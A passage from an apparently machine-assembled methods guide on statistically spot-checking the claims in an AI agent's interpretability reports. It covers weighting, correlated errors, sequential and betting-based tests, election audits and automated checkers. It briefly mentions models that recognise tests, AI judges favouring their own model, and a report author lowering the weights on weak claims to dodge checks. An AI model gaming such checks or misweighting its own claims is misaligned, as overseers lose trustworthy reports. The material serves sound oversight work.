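| C. Head 7.5 lowers the name's score because of what head 4.1 passes | B and E | 10 | 40 |
| D. The model answers by finding the repeated name and suppressing it | C | 30 | 30 |
| E. Head 7.5 lowers the repeated name's score | – | 2 | 42 |

If head 4.1 does not detect the repeated name, claims B, C and D fail along with claim A, and only claim E still holds. An error in a 2-point claim then removes 52 points. The Stringer and Gaffke bounds both require that an error be no larger than the item's own value, so the checker can't simply record a taint of 26.

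Giving each claim all the points that depend on it would make its weight large enough but would count the headline's 30 points five times. A simpler remedy is to always re-test claims A, B, C and E, along with the ten headline claims. If these four claims and the headline they support are part of the example report, and no other claim has dependants, the remaining 186 claims carry 676 points and require 41 draws. The whole check then grows from 52 re-tests to 55.

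The arrows in such a graph need to be checked as carefully as the claims. If heads 4.2, 4.3 and 4.4 also detected the name, the headline claim could still hold without head 4.1, and the chain from A to D would be wrong. An author who draws too few arrows hides which claims the report depends on, so someone else should check the arrows before claims are sampled.

### Fixing the weights and reporting the result

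The checker should publish the weights with the frozen list. Otherwise, the checker may be tempted to decide that a failed claim was not very important. If one connection claim fails completely, the Stringer bound for the example report is 7.9%. Reducing that claim's weight from ten points to one after the failure would have the same effect as a taint of 0.1, lowering the bound to about 5.3%.

The choice of weights can also hide errors before the draw. If someone mistakenly gives 2 points to a claim that deserves 30, the claim has an 88% chance of not being selected. A claim with no points is never selected, so auditors examine items with a recorded value of zero separately. A minimum weight, such as the 2 points used here, gives every claim some chance of selection.

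The author should not set the weights, because an author may know which claims are weak and could give them low weights. Suppose ten connection claims are wrong. If each is worth ten points, 42 independent draws miss all ten less than 0.2% of the time. If the author had lowered each to one point, the same 5% plan would miss all ten about half the time. The reader should set the weights, or two people who haven't seen the re-tests should set them independently and then resolve any disagreements.

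People will still disagree about the weights, but the checker can report the bound under several weightings without more re-tests. Suppose all 52 re-tests pass, so at most 50 of the original points are wrong. If every claim counts equally, the worst case is 25 wrong component claims, since each is worth only 2 points, and the bound on the ordinary error rate is 12.5%. Another reader might value connection claims at 20 points instead of 10, which raises the report's total to 1,400. The worst case is then five wrong connection claims, which are worth 100 of the 1,400 points, or 7.1%.

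These bounds follow from the same limit of 50 points, so they all hold at once with 95% confidence, and adding more doesn't lower that confidence. The next table compares the plans when every re-test passes.

| Plan for the example report | Re-tests | Hours | Bound if every claim counts equally | Bound weighted by points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 51 | 94 | 4.5% | 27% |
| Larger simple random sample | 155 | 287 | 0.5% | 3.0% |
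| Monetary-unit sampling | 52 | 190 | 12.5% | 5.0% |
| Stratified sample | 52 | 190 | 10.5% | 4.2% |

With about 50 re-tests, no plan in the table brings both bounds to 5% or less. A reader who will act on the headline findings should use one of the plans based on points. Someone who wants to know how often an agent makes mistakes of any kind should use a simple random sample. If the report must serve both purposes, the checker should publish both bounds and the list of points, so readers who disagree with the weights can recalculate with their own.

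## What if many claims are wrong for the same reason?

One mistake in an experiment can make many claims wrong. The upper bounds calculated so far still hold if the checker draws claims one by one at random and applies the result only to the report they came from. Shared mistakes matter when the checker re-tests whole experiments to save time, or wants to judge the agent's other reports. They matter most when the re-tests repeat the original mistake.

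### How claims come to fail together

A claim group is a set of claims that rest on the same experiment, code or data and so tend to be wrong together. In the example report, each of the 20 experiments supports a group of ten claims. The table lists some ways many claims could be wrong together.

| Shared cause | Example | Claims that may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Misplaced intervention | A function meant to patch layer 7 patches layer 8 | Every claim from an experiment that calls the function |
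| Bad baseline | The agent sets a head's output to zero, although later parts of the network rely on its average | Every effect measured against zero |
| Narrow prompts | The repeated name comes last in every prompt | Every claim that a head detects the repetition, if it really responds to the position |
| Wrong feature label | A feature labelled "medication" handles instructions in general | Every later claim that uses the label |
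| False premise | Head 4.1 does not detect repeated names | Every claim that rests on this one |

Nobody seems to have counted how often each of these happens in agents' reports. Groups can also be larger than they look. If all 20 experiments call the same patching function, a bug in it could make most of the 200 claims wrong. The evidence column of the claim list should therefore include shared code and prompts as well as the experiment.

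### Why a random draw still works

Suppose *b* of the *N* claims on a list are wrong and the checker draws *n*. There are C(*N*, *n*) possible samples, and simple random sampling makes them all equally likely. A sample with exactly *k* wrong claims combines *k* of the *b* wrong claims with *n* − *k* of the *N* − *b* right ones, so the chance of drawing such a sample is

C(*b*, *k*) × C(*N* − *b*, *n* − *k*) / C(*N*, *n*).

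The chances given by the formula depend on how many claims are wrong, but not on which ones or why. The upper bound is calculated from those chances alone, so it is equally reliable whether the errors are clustered or scattered.

Errors may arise by chance, for example because the agent sometimes patches the wrong layer, but each claim on the frozen list is already right or wrong when the sample is drawn. The bound fails at most 5% of the time for every possible list, so it also fails at most 5% of the time on average over all the lists the agent might have produced.

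Suppose ten claims in the example report are wrong. A sample of 51 claims misses all ten 4.9% of the time, whether the errors come from one bad experiment or ten different ones. If all 51 claims pass, the checker can therefore rule out ten or more wrong claims with about 95% confidence, even if a single experiment would have caused them all.

### Re-testing whole experiments

Much of the work in a re-test goes into finding the data, loading the model and getting the code to run. Once this is done for one claim, re-testing the others from the same experiment may take little extra time. Drawing a few experiments at random and re-testing every claim in them, which statisticians call cluster sampling, can therefore save time. However, each further claim from the same experiment usually adds less new information than a claim from a different one.

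The intra-group correlation, ρ, measures how strongly claims in a group tend to be wrong together. If the overall error rate is *p* and one claim in a group is wrong, the chance that another claim in that group is wrong is *p* + ρ(1 − *p*). When ρ is 0, this is *p*, and when ρ is 1, the other claim is certain to be wrong. With an error rate of 5% and ρ = 0.3, the chance is 33.5%.

The design effect is the factor by which this correlation inflates the variance of an estimate. Let each re-test result have variance σ². The sum of *m* independent results has variance *m*σ². In a group of *m* claims, each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of ρσ², which brings the total to *m*σ² × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]. The design effect is therefore

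1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of re-tests by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent re-tests that would be equally informative. Suppose a checker draws six experiments from the example report and re-tests all 60 of their claims. With ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 60 re-tests are as informative as about 16 independent ones. If all 60 pass, the long-list bound is about 17% instead of 4.9%.

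The value of 0.3 is an illustration, since no study appears to have measured ρ for mechanism reports. *Who Gets Named* (2026) found a similar value in a study of when language models name individual people. The models answered each of 120 prompts 20 times, and the correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258. This gave a design effect of 5.90, so the 2,400 answers provided about as much information as 407 independent answers.

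Adding claims from the same experiment soon adds little information. The effective size of one group, *m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ), cannot exceed 1/ρ. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) contains a derivation for human ratings of chatbots that implies the same limit. With ρ = 0.3, ten claims are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, 21 to 3, and a thousand to less than 3.4. If ρ is 1, a group counts as a single observation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the same extreme case for reading tests that ask a language model several questions about each passage.

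The 17% figure is rough. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls putting an effective sample size into the usual formula a first-order heuristic, and recommends a beta-binomial model instead, in which each group has its own error rate drawn from a beta distribution. Under that model, the bound for six clean experiments with ρ = 0.3 is about 11%. With the same ρ, the bound would be about 19% if most experiments were entirely right and the others had about half their claims wrong. A clean sample contains no failures, so it can't be used to estimate ρ or to tell these two patterns apart.

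A checker who wants a guarantee without guessing ρ should count each experiment once. If seven of the 20 experiments contained errors, a random sample of six would miss all seven 4.4% of the time. If six contained errors, the sample would miss them all 7.7% of the time, which is too often to rule out. So even if all six sampled experiments are clean, there could still be six bad experiments among the other 14. In the worst case, every claim in the six bad experiments is wrong, so the upper bound is 60 wrong claims, or 30% of the list.

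In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn mathematics problems into templates, each with a program that computes the answer, so that every problem became a family of variants. Experts solved 209 new variants without seeing the code and accepted them all. The paper reports an upper bound of 1.4% on the error rate if the variants are treated as independent. Because variants in a family share an answer program, it also reports a bound that counts each of the 149 families once, which is 2.0%. The two bounds are close because no family supplied more than two variants. If the 209 variants had come from 21 families of about ten each, the second bound would have been 13%.

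### Many experiments or a few in full?

Re-testing whole experiments takes less time per claim, but the time saved has to be large to make up for the weaker bound. Suppose an experiment takes four hours to set up and each claim then takes one hour to re-test. The table compares four ways of allocating 60 re-tests on the example report, assuming every re-tested claim passes. The bounds hold however the errors are arranged.

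| Design | Experiments set up | Hours | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 claims drawn singly | 19.5 on average | 138 | 4% |
| Three claims from each of 20 experiments | 20 | 140 | 4% |
| Five claims from each of 12 experiments | 12 | 108 | 12% |
| All ten claims from each of six experiments | 6 | 84 | 30% |

In the third design, the checker samples in stages, first drawing experiments and then drawing claims within them. The second design takes almost the same time as single draws and gives the same bound, but it always includes claims from every experiment, so the checker can't miss an experiment whose claims are all wrong. With 60 single draws, the checker would miss one such experiment 2.6% of the time.

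In about the time it takes to re-test six whole experiments, the checker could get a tighter bound with fewer re-tests by drawing claims individually. Re-testing 27 claims drawn this way takes about 89 hours, because they come from 15 or 16 experiments on average. If they all pass, the bound is 9.5% instead of 30%.

Twelve clean experiments, with all 120 of their claims re-tested, give a bound of 10%, close to the 9.5% from 27 single draws. They require about 3.5 fewer set-ups but 93 more re-tests, so they save time only if setting up an experiment takes at least 27 times as long as re-testing a claim. Set-up might take that long if it means training a new transcoder each time, but probably not if it means running a saved script.

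Someone who wants to estimate the error rate can choose the number of claims per experiment with a formula. If set-up costs *S* and each claim costs *c*, the most precise estimate for a given budget comes from taking about

*m* = √[(*S*/*c*) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

claims from each experiment. With *S*/*c* = 4 and ρ = 0.3, this is three claims. The formula assumes that there are many more experiments than the checker will visit, so for a report with only 20 it is a rough guide.

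An estimate from a handful of experiments also needs a wider margin of error than the design effect alone suggests. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated studies with several texts per person and found that formula-based intervals were accurate only after adjusting both the effective sample size and the degrees of freedom, a number that reflects how well the data determine the variance. Six experiments give five degrees of freedom, so the usual multiplier of 1.96 becomes 2.57. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, a common rule is to have at least about 50 groups before trusting standard errors calculated from groups. With 11 to 20 groups, tests that should give false alarms 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time.

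A pilot study could estimate ρ, but it should treat measurements and interpretations separately if they come from different experiments. Otherwise the gap between their average error rates will look like correlation within experiments. In one comparison in *Who Gets Named*, pooling two sets of prompts with different averages gave a design effect of 5.35, compared with 3.83 when it was calculated within each set.

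Shared code can also reduce the checking needed. *Characteristics of Audit Sampling*, a chapter in the 2017 guide from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, points out that a computer system processes transactions consistently unless someone changes it. If the controls over such changes work, testing an automated control once for each type of operation may be enough. Similarly, a checker could examine a script thoroughly once and use file hashes to confirm that every experiment ran the same version.

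Consistent code can still be wrong for some inputs. Cheng and colleagues also generated harder problems by changing the underlying computation. Some of the new answer programs passed every automatic check but mishandled boundary cases, such as when an answer had to be a whole number. Similarly, a script that measures one head correctly might fail on the last layer, so the checker should also examine unusual cases.

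### From one report to the agent's next

A laboratory that uses an agent every week may want to know how reliable the agent is in general. The unit of analysis for that question is the report, because a fault may affect all the claims in one report and none in another. Treating 51 claims from one report as 51 independent observations of the agent is what the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert called pseudoreplication. *GYROval* describes the same mistake in tests of language models.

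Suppose a bug affects some of an agent's reports and a full check would always reveal it. Re-testing all 200 claims in one report and finding no bug still leaves an upper bound of 95% on the share of reports with the bug, because at that share, one report in 20 would be clean. Twenty clean reports lower the bound to 14%, and 59 lower it to just below 5%.

To bound the agent's average error rate, the checker can draw 59 reports at random from a large archive and re-test one random claim from each, which is much faster than checking all 59 reports in full. Because each claim comes from a different report, the draws are independent. If all 59 pass, the average error rate across the archive is below 5% with 95% confidence. This takes more set-up work than re-testing 59 claims from one report, but claims from one report could not support a conclusion about the whole archive.

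Tests built from templates have a similar problem. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system for auditing AI models. In the main study, a language model wrote 120 test scenarios, five for each of 24 combinations of behaviour and circumstances. The paper warns that scenarios from the same template or combination may be dependent, so the reported intervals may be too narrow. If ρ within a combination were 0.3, the design effect would be 2.2, and the 120 scenarios would provide about as much information as 55 independent ones.

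A larger sample also can't justify applying the result to a different setting. As Fogliato and colleagues explain, more test conversations give a more precise rate for the kind of conversations tested, but a claim about ordinary users needs a separate argument linking the two. Similarly, an error rate measured on an archive of mechanism reports may no longer apply if the agent gets a new underlying model or moves from GPT-2 small to a much larger network.

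### Re-tests that repeat the original mistake

Suppose a faulty patching function makes 50 of the 200 claims in the example report wrong, and the checker's re-tests call the same function. All 50 wrong claims pass, so even re-testing all 200 claims would not expose the fault. A sample of 51 contains about 13 of the wrong claims on average. If the other claims are right, the checker finds no failures and reports an upper bound of 4.5% on the error rate, although the true rate is 25%. The 4.5% is still a valid bound on the share of claims that would fail this particular re-test.

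Auditors call this nonsampling risk. The PCAOB standard notes that an auditor can apply a procedure to every transaction and still miss a material error. It says good planning and supervision can make the risk negligible, but that seems optimistic for mechanism reports, because the checker may not know which assumptions the code contains.

By Bayes' rule, a pass on a re-test with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 divides the odds that the claim is wrong by 0.95/0.10, or 9.5. But if a shared bug makes wrong claims pass as often as right ones, any number of passes leaves the odds unchanged.

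Kaur makes a similar argument about models that recognise when someone is testing them. If such a model follows a single strategy throughout, all the results together can't carry more information than that strategy does.

Running the same AI checker several times is a common way to get re-tests that share faults. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate the same answers ten times. Across 21 combinations of model and prompt on one benchmark, the correlation between a model's ratings of the same answer ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. There was no clear sign that larger models repeated their errors less.

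A different model is more likely to flag different problems. When Fogliato and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 judge the same 120 conversations for deception, the two reported similar compliance rates, 82% and 80%, but both flagged only 10 of the 36 conversations that at least one flagged. In a further comparison of three models, each of these two judges gave its highest compliance rate to conversations by its own model. That could reflect shared blind spots or coincidence. Either way, the model that wrote a mechanism report seems a poor choice to be the only one re-testing it.

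The best protection is to redo some of the re-tests without any of the original code. The checker can pick 27 of the 51 sampled claims at random and ask someone else to re-test them with newly written code. These 27 are still a random sample of the whole list, so if they all pass, the upper bound from these re-tests alone is 9.5%, and it doesn't depend on the shared function. The new code should also use different prompts and a new baseline, since a faithful rewrite could repeat the author's poor choice of either.

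### What to do after a failure

Reviewers should look for the cause of any failed claim, because other claims may have the same fault. The FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 530* (2009) requires auditors to investigate every error they find in a sample. If several errors share a feature, such as a location or a type of transaction, the auditor may decide to find every item with that feature and test those too. The PCAOB also asks auditors to consider whether an error came from carelessness, a misunderstanding or fraud, since fraud usually has broader implications.

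Suppose one of the 51 sampled claims fails because the agent set a head's output to zero instead of its average. The checker should re-test the other nine claims from that experiment and search the code for other experiments that did the same. The author should then correct both the code and the sentence. Cheng and colleagues worked this way when experts at first accepted only 1,733 of 2,299 harder problems. They traced each error to the program, the wording or the range of inputs, fixed it there, and repeated the checks and the audit on the new version. This recovered another 454 problems, raising the accepted share to 95.1%.

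The checker must not drop the failure from the calculation just because its cause is now known. In the 2009 FRC text of ISA 530, a narrow exception for anomalies lets the auditor avoid projecting such an error onto the unsampled items, but the error still counts towards the total if nobody corrects it. The PCAOB standard on sampling has no such exception.

Practice varies more than these rules suggest. Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, surveyed six large firms. One firm prohibited treating errors as anomalies. Another said its teams treated errors as anomalies in less than half of the cases where they sampled account balances or transactions, and that they didn't have to consult anyone outside the engagement.

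An unusual cause is a weak reason to dismiss an error. According to *Characteristics of Audit Sampling*, an error from an unusual circumstance may be a sign of other unusual errors. If ten claims in the example report were each wrong for a different unusual reason, a sample of 51 would include two or three of them on average. A checker who dismissed each one as a one-off would record no errors in the sample.

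The checker can subtract errors that the author has corrected from the upper bound on wrong claims. After one failure in 51 re-tests, the upper bound for the example report is 16. Suppose the failed claim comes from an experiment with ten claims, and re-testing all ten shows that seven are wrong, including the sampled one. If the author corrects all seven, the upper bound falls to nine, or 4.5% of the list. This works only if the corrected claims pass their own re-tests and nothing else in the report has changed.

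Another option is to draw more claims from the unchanged list. Two of the firms surveyed by Christensen and colleagues said an auditor testing a control could double the sample and still rely on the control if no further deviations appeared. This is reasonable if the auditor fixes the rule in advance. Suppose a checker will accept the example report if the first 51 re-tests all pass, or if one of them fails and 51 more all pass. A report with ten wrong claims would then be accepted 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.9% without the second chance. A third firm usually didn't extend its samples, because it expected to keep finding deviations.

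A repair to shared code usually changes results throughout the report, so the checker needs a new frozen list and a new random sample. A claim drawn in both samples keeps its earlier verdict if neither the claim nor anything it depends on has changed. About 13 of the 51 claims in the new sample would also have been in the old one.

Each new round gives a bad report another chance to pass. If every corrected version still had ten wrong claims, the report would have a 4.9% chance of passing a single round, but a 22% chance of passing at least one of five. The checker can keep the total risk below 5% by allowing at most five rounds and a 1% risk in each. Passing a round then requires 73 clean re-tests instead of 51, so the author has a good reason to find the shared faults before the first draw.

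## Can early stopping or an automated checker save re-tests?

Re-testing can stop early without weakening the guarantee if the method allows for it from the start. Stopping early often saves a third or more of the re-tests when a report is clearly good or clearly bad. An automated checker, such as a language model that scores every claim for likely errors, saves much less unless its scores closely match the real errors.

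### Looking at the results too soon

Extending a 59-claim plan to 93 re-tests after one failure raises the risk of accepting a long report with a 5% error rate to about 7.5%. The risk rises further if the checker recalculates the exact 95% upper bound after every re-test and accepts the report as soon as the bound is 5% or lower. The next three chances to accept come after 124 re-tests with two failures, 153 with three and 181 with four, and they bring the risk to 11.7%.

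*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that someone who collects data until an ordinary test gives a significant result will almost certainly get one eventually, even when there is no effect. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) mentions a study whose lead author later disavowed its conclusion, partly because the team had checked the results while still collecting data.

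If the plan is 59 re-tests with no failures allowed, the checker can stop at the first failure without changing the result. For a report with 15% of its claims wrong, that happens after about seven re-tests on average. The checker then knows that the report failed but has only a rough idea of what share of its claims are wrong.

### Wald's test

In the 1940s, when factories wanted quicker inspections, Abraham Wald developed a test for data that arrive one item at a time. The checker chooses an acceptable error rate and an unacceptable one, say 1% and 5%, and keeps a running ratio of the results' probability under the first to their probability under the second. Each pass multiplies the ratio by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042, and each failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. To keep the risks of accepting a bad report and rejecting a good one at about 5% each, the checker accepts the report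 when the ratio reaches 19 and rejects it when the ratio falls to 1/19.

Acceptance takes 72 re-tests if they all pass, and each failure adds about 39 to the number of passes needed. Two failures in the first eight re-tests are enough to reject. Wald's approximate formulas give an average of 107 re-tests if 1% of claims are wrong and 64 if 5% are. The true averages are somewhat higher because the last failure usually moves the ratio well past the lower line. The fixed plan with the same two risks needs 181 re-tests.

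The drawback is that the checker has to keep re-testing until the rule gives a decision. If time runs out with the ratio at 10, the checker has no decision.

### Betting against a bad report

A newer method gives a valid result whenever the checker stops. The checker starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets against the statement "at least 5% of the claims are wrong". Before each draw, the checker stakes a share *f* of this wealth on a pass. If the claim passes, the wealth grows by *f*/19 of its value, and if the claim fails, the checker loses the stake. With an error rate of exactly 5%, the average change is

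0.95 × *f*/19 − 0.05 × *f* = 0,

so the game is fair. With a higher error rate, the checker loses on average.

If many players of a fair or losing game each start with 1 and stop if they reach 20, their average wealth can't exceed 1, so at most one in 20 of them can ever reach 20. Jean Ville published this result, known as Ville's inequality, in 1939. The checker can therefore reject the statement if the checker's wealth reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of rejecting a true statement. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes such winnings as a general measure of evidence, called an e-value.

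The largest possible bet is *f* = 1. Each pass then multiplies the wealth by 1/0.95, so 59 passes bring it to 20, which is the 59-claim rule. A single failure reduces the wealth to zero, and it can't recover. With half that bet, reaching 20 takes 116 passes, but a failure only halves the wealth, and about 27 more passes make up the loss. Betting 80% gives the same multipliers as Wald's ratio for a 1% failure rate against 5%.

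The table shows how many re-tests, including failures, it takes to accept a report with a long list of claims. A checker using the fixed plan has to choose a row before starting, but one using the betting method can continue after a failure.

| Failures | Fixed plan | Full bet | 80% bet | Half bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 59 | 73 | 116 |
| 1 | 93 | never | 113 | 144 |
| 2 | 124 | never | 153 | 171 |
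| 3 | 153 | never | 193 | 199 |

Wealth grows fastest in the long run if the checker stakes a fraction *f* = 1 − *p*/0.05 of it, where *p* is the true error rate. This is 80% when 1% of claims are wrong and 50% when 2.5% are. Nobody knows *p*, but a bad guess only slows the growth. The author's own estimate of its error rate is therefore harmless for choosing the stake, though it is dangerous as a reason to skip checking. With 1% of claims wrong and an 80% stake, wealth reaches 20 after about 120 re-tests on average.

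These figures assume that the checker puts each claim back before the next draw. If claims are not put back, the fair odds improve after every pass, because the supposed wrong claims make up more of what is left. For the example report and the statement "at least ten of the 200 claims are wrong", the first pass at full stake multiplies the wealth by 200/190 and the second by 199/189. The wealth reaches 20 after 51 passes, again matching the fixed plan. An 80% stake takes 61 passes, and a half stake takes 87. The 80% stake doesn't require the checker to choose in advance how many failures to allow, but if one claim fails along the way, it needs about 90 re-tests, compared with 78 for a fixed plan that allowed one failure from the start.

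*The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test* (2020) points out that the guarantee holds whatever the reason for stopping, even if someone runs out of money or follows a stopping rule that nobody wrote down, provided the decision to stop depends only on past results. A second checker can also continue from the first one's wealth.

The checker gets an upper bound on the error rate by playing a separate game against every possible rate and keeping the rates for which the wealth has stayed below 20. Repeating this after each re-test gives a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that have a 95% probability of all being correct. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) develops the method for any values between known limits, so it also works for claims that are partly wrong.

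Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, compared ordinary intervals with a confidence sequence in 200 simulated evaluations of up to 3,000 results each. When they recalculated the ordinary intervals after every result, all the intervals contained the true rate in only 53.5% of the runs. The confidence sequence contained it throughout in 99.5% of the runs, but was wider on average at the end. Their confidence sequence assumes that the underlying rate stays the same from draw to draw, so it doesn't suit sampling without replacement from a short claim list.

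### How election officials use it

Risk-limiting audits, in which election officials check randomly chosen paper ballots, do sample without replacement. *RiLACS* (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021) runs these audits with confidence sequences. A ballot scores 1 if it is for the reported winner, 0 if it is for the loser and ½ if it is invalid. The reported winner really won if the average over all ballots is above ½, so the audit ends when the lower limit of the confidence sequence rises above ½.

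If the reported result is false, the chance of confirming it is at most the risk limit, for example 5%. Officials can continue the audit after confirming the result for extra assurance, or abandon it at any time and count all the ballots, without raising that chance.

The reported totals determine the bet. If the reported result is 2,750 votes to 2,250, the formula of Waudby-Smith and colleagues multiplies the wealth by about 1.1 for each of the winner's ballots and by about 0.9 for each of the loser's. If the report is accurate, the wealth reaches 20 after roughly 600 ballots on average. Small errors in the totals hardly matter, but large ones can make the audit much longer. To avoid relying on the totals, officials can divide the wealth among many simultaneous bets of different sizes. The combined bet is still fair, and the bets that suit the real margin soon account for most of the wealth.

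A checker can hedge in the same way by putting half the wealth on the full bet and half on the 80% bet. On a long list, acceptance then takes 64 re-tests if all are clean. If one fails, the half on the full bet is lost, and acceptance takes 130 re-tests in total.

Waudby-Smith and colleagues illustrate the method with the 2019 Canadian election. In the district of Waterloo, the Liberal candidate received 31,085 of 63,708 votes. The audit compared the Liberals with each of six rivals and confirmed the win after about 160 ballots. It needed no correction for making six comparisons, because the audit ends only when all six succeed. If the Liberals had actually lost to one rival, that comparison alone would have kept the risk of wrongly confirming the win below the limit.

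When a race is close, the kind of check matters more than the stopping rule. An audit that only tallies ballots needs roughly 60,000 of them at a 1% margin, by the same calculation that gave 600 at 10%. If officials can compare each paper ballot with the machine's record of it, the figure is around 1,200, according to Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026) in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*. A re-test resembles the second kind of audit, since it compares one recorded claim with a fresh result.

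Fuller and colleagues also warn that the savings depend on a trustworthy count of the ballots in each batch. If the errors in that count are about as large as the winning margin, the audit's guarantee may fail. In their model of large states with moderate margins, this counting takes 95% to 99% of the audit time. Preparing a claim list could similarly take up most of the time in a spot-check once sampling is efficient.

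### When claims carry different weights

Some claims in a report matter more than others, unlike ballots, which all count equally. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, by Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, extends the betting method to items of unequal value. The goal is to estimate the share of a company's recorded money that is misstated, to within a chosen margin such as 5 percentage points, using as few manual checks as possible.

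Let *w* be an item's share of the total value, *f* the fraction of that value that is wrong, and *q* the chance of drawing the item next. When the auditor checks an item, the result enters the game as

*Z* = *f* × *w*/*q*.

Dividing by *q* makes up for drawing some items more often than others. Whatever drawing rule the auditor uses, the average of *Z* equals the misstated share still hidden among the unchecked items. If someone supposes that the total misstated share is *m*, then *Z* should average *m* minus what the auditor has already found. Call this μ. The wealth in the game against *m* changes by the factor

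1 + λ(*Z* − μ),

where λ is the size of the bet. To bet that the share is smaller than *m*, the auditor uses a negative λ. The auditor may change λ and *q* before every draw, using anything learned so far.

When they have no other information about the items, Shekhar and colleagues draw them with probability proportional to their value, as in monetary-unit sampling, except that each checked item leaves the list. For the example report, suppose the checker bets everything against "at least 50 of the 1,000 points are wrong". If *R* points remain unchecked, a pass multiplies the wealth by *R*/(*R* − 50). The big claims tend to come up early, so *R* shrinks quickly and later passes multiply the wealth by more. If every claim is right, the wealth reaches 20 after about 43 re-tests and 150 hours on average, versus 52 re-tests and 190 hours for the earlier plan based on points. Betting 80% of the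 wealth instead takes about 50 re-tests and 170 hours, but leaves some wealth after a failure.

The auditor can also use arithmetic to limit the misstated share, which must be at least the amount already found and at most that amount plus everything unchecked. Shekhar and colleagues combine these guaranteed limits with the limits from the game, which helps most when a few large items hold much of the value.

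Tests of the method used simulated accounts of 200 items, in which the large items were worth on average 10 to 1,000 times as much as the small ones. Either the large items were 40% to 50% misstated and the small ones at most 1%, or the reverse. Drawing by value gave narrower intervals than uniform drawing in all four cases, and the advantage grew when there were fewer large items. Uniform drawing without the arithmetic limits had to check all 200 items to reach a margin of 5 points. In every set-up, the betting intervals were also narrower than those from two simpler formulas.

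In these accounts, every item is at least slightly wrong, whereas most claims in a decent mechanism report are right. This difference matters once predictions are used.

### Using scores without trusting them

Suppose an automated checker gives each claim a score *S* that predicts how wrong the claim is. Shekhar and colleagues prove that the ideal chance of drawing an item is proportional to *w* × *f*, and *S* can stand in for the unknown *f*. When each score was within 10% of the true *f*, drawing by *w* × *S* needed fewer checks than drawing by value alone. But the method needs a guaranteed limit on the error in each score. When most claims have *f* = 0, such a guarantee would require the checker to identify every correct claim, which would make the re-tests unnecessary.

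Their second method, a control variate, requires no guarantee. A control variate is a quantity that has a known average of zero and tends to vary with the result. Here, *U* is the drawn item's score minus the average score under the drawing rule. The auditor replaces *Z* with *Z* + β*U*. Because *U* averages zero, the game stays fair for any β chosen before the draw.

If a sample happens to include many suspicious-looking claims, the auditor should expect more failures than usual, and β*U* removes that part of the random variation. The auditor estimates β from the draws so far. If high scores have gone with large errors, β becomes strongly negative and the game is less noisy. If the scores have had nothing to do with the errors, β stays near zero and the scores have almost no effect.

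Shekhar and colleagues varied the quality of the scores by mixing the true values with random noise, in accounts with 40 large items and 160 small ones. The better the scores, the fewer checks the auditor needed, though poor scores made little difference either way. They then used house sales near Seattle, with prices as the recorded values and artificial errors. Two sets of scores, with correlations of 0.71 and 0.82 with the errors, both reduced the number of checks, and the second reduced it more. The auditor can also send out several items at once and combine the results, which suits a team re-testing claims in parallel.

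*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to a sample of fixed size. It combines a few trusted results with many machine predictions and assumes nothing about how the machine makes them. Suppose an automated checker flags 60 of the 200 claims in the example report (30%). A person re-tests 50 claims chosen at random. The checker had flagged 12 of them (24%), and five of the 50 fail (10%), so the flagged share in the sample is 14 points higher than the failure rate. Subtracting 14 points from 30% gives an estimated failure rate of 16% for the whole list.

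The estimate is higher than the plain 10% because the sample contained too few suspicious claims. If the flags are mostly noise, this adjustment makes the estimate worse. *PPI++* (2023) notes that the original intervals can be wider than those from the trusted results alone, and weights the adjustment by the quality of the predictions. With a weight of 0.2, the estimate would be 10% + 0.2 × (30% − 24%) = 11.2%.

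This approach is safer than correcting the machine's verdicts with a single sensitivity and specificity, because those rates can vary with the material. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of AI judges that decide whether a web agent completed its task. One judge recognised 84% of successes in the shortest runs but 18% in the longest. In their own simulation with four agents, the standard correction was off by as much as 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. Combining the judge's verdicts with random human checks kept the average error below 0.3 points for every agent.

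### How many re-tests does a checker save?

The savings depend on ρ², the square of the correlation between the scores and the true errors. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, derives the number of human reviews *n* needed to match the precision of *n*\* reviews without a model. If the model scores *N* items,

*n* = *N*(1 − ρ²) / (*N*/*n*\* − ρ²).

With ρ² = 0.7 and 2,000 scored items, 65 human reviews are as good as 200. Scoring more items helps less and less, because *n* never falls below *n*\*(1 − ρ²), which is 60 here. With ρ² = 0.1 the limit would be 180.

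For a checker that simply flags claims, ρ² follows from its sensitivity Se and specificity Sp. If π is the error rate and *p* is the share of claims the checker flags,

ρ² = (Se + Sp − 1)² × π(1 − π) / [*p*(1 − *p*)].

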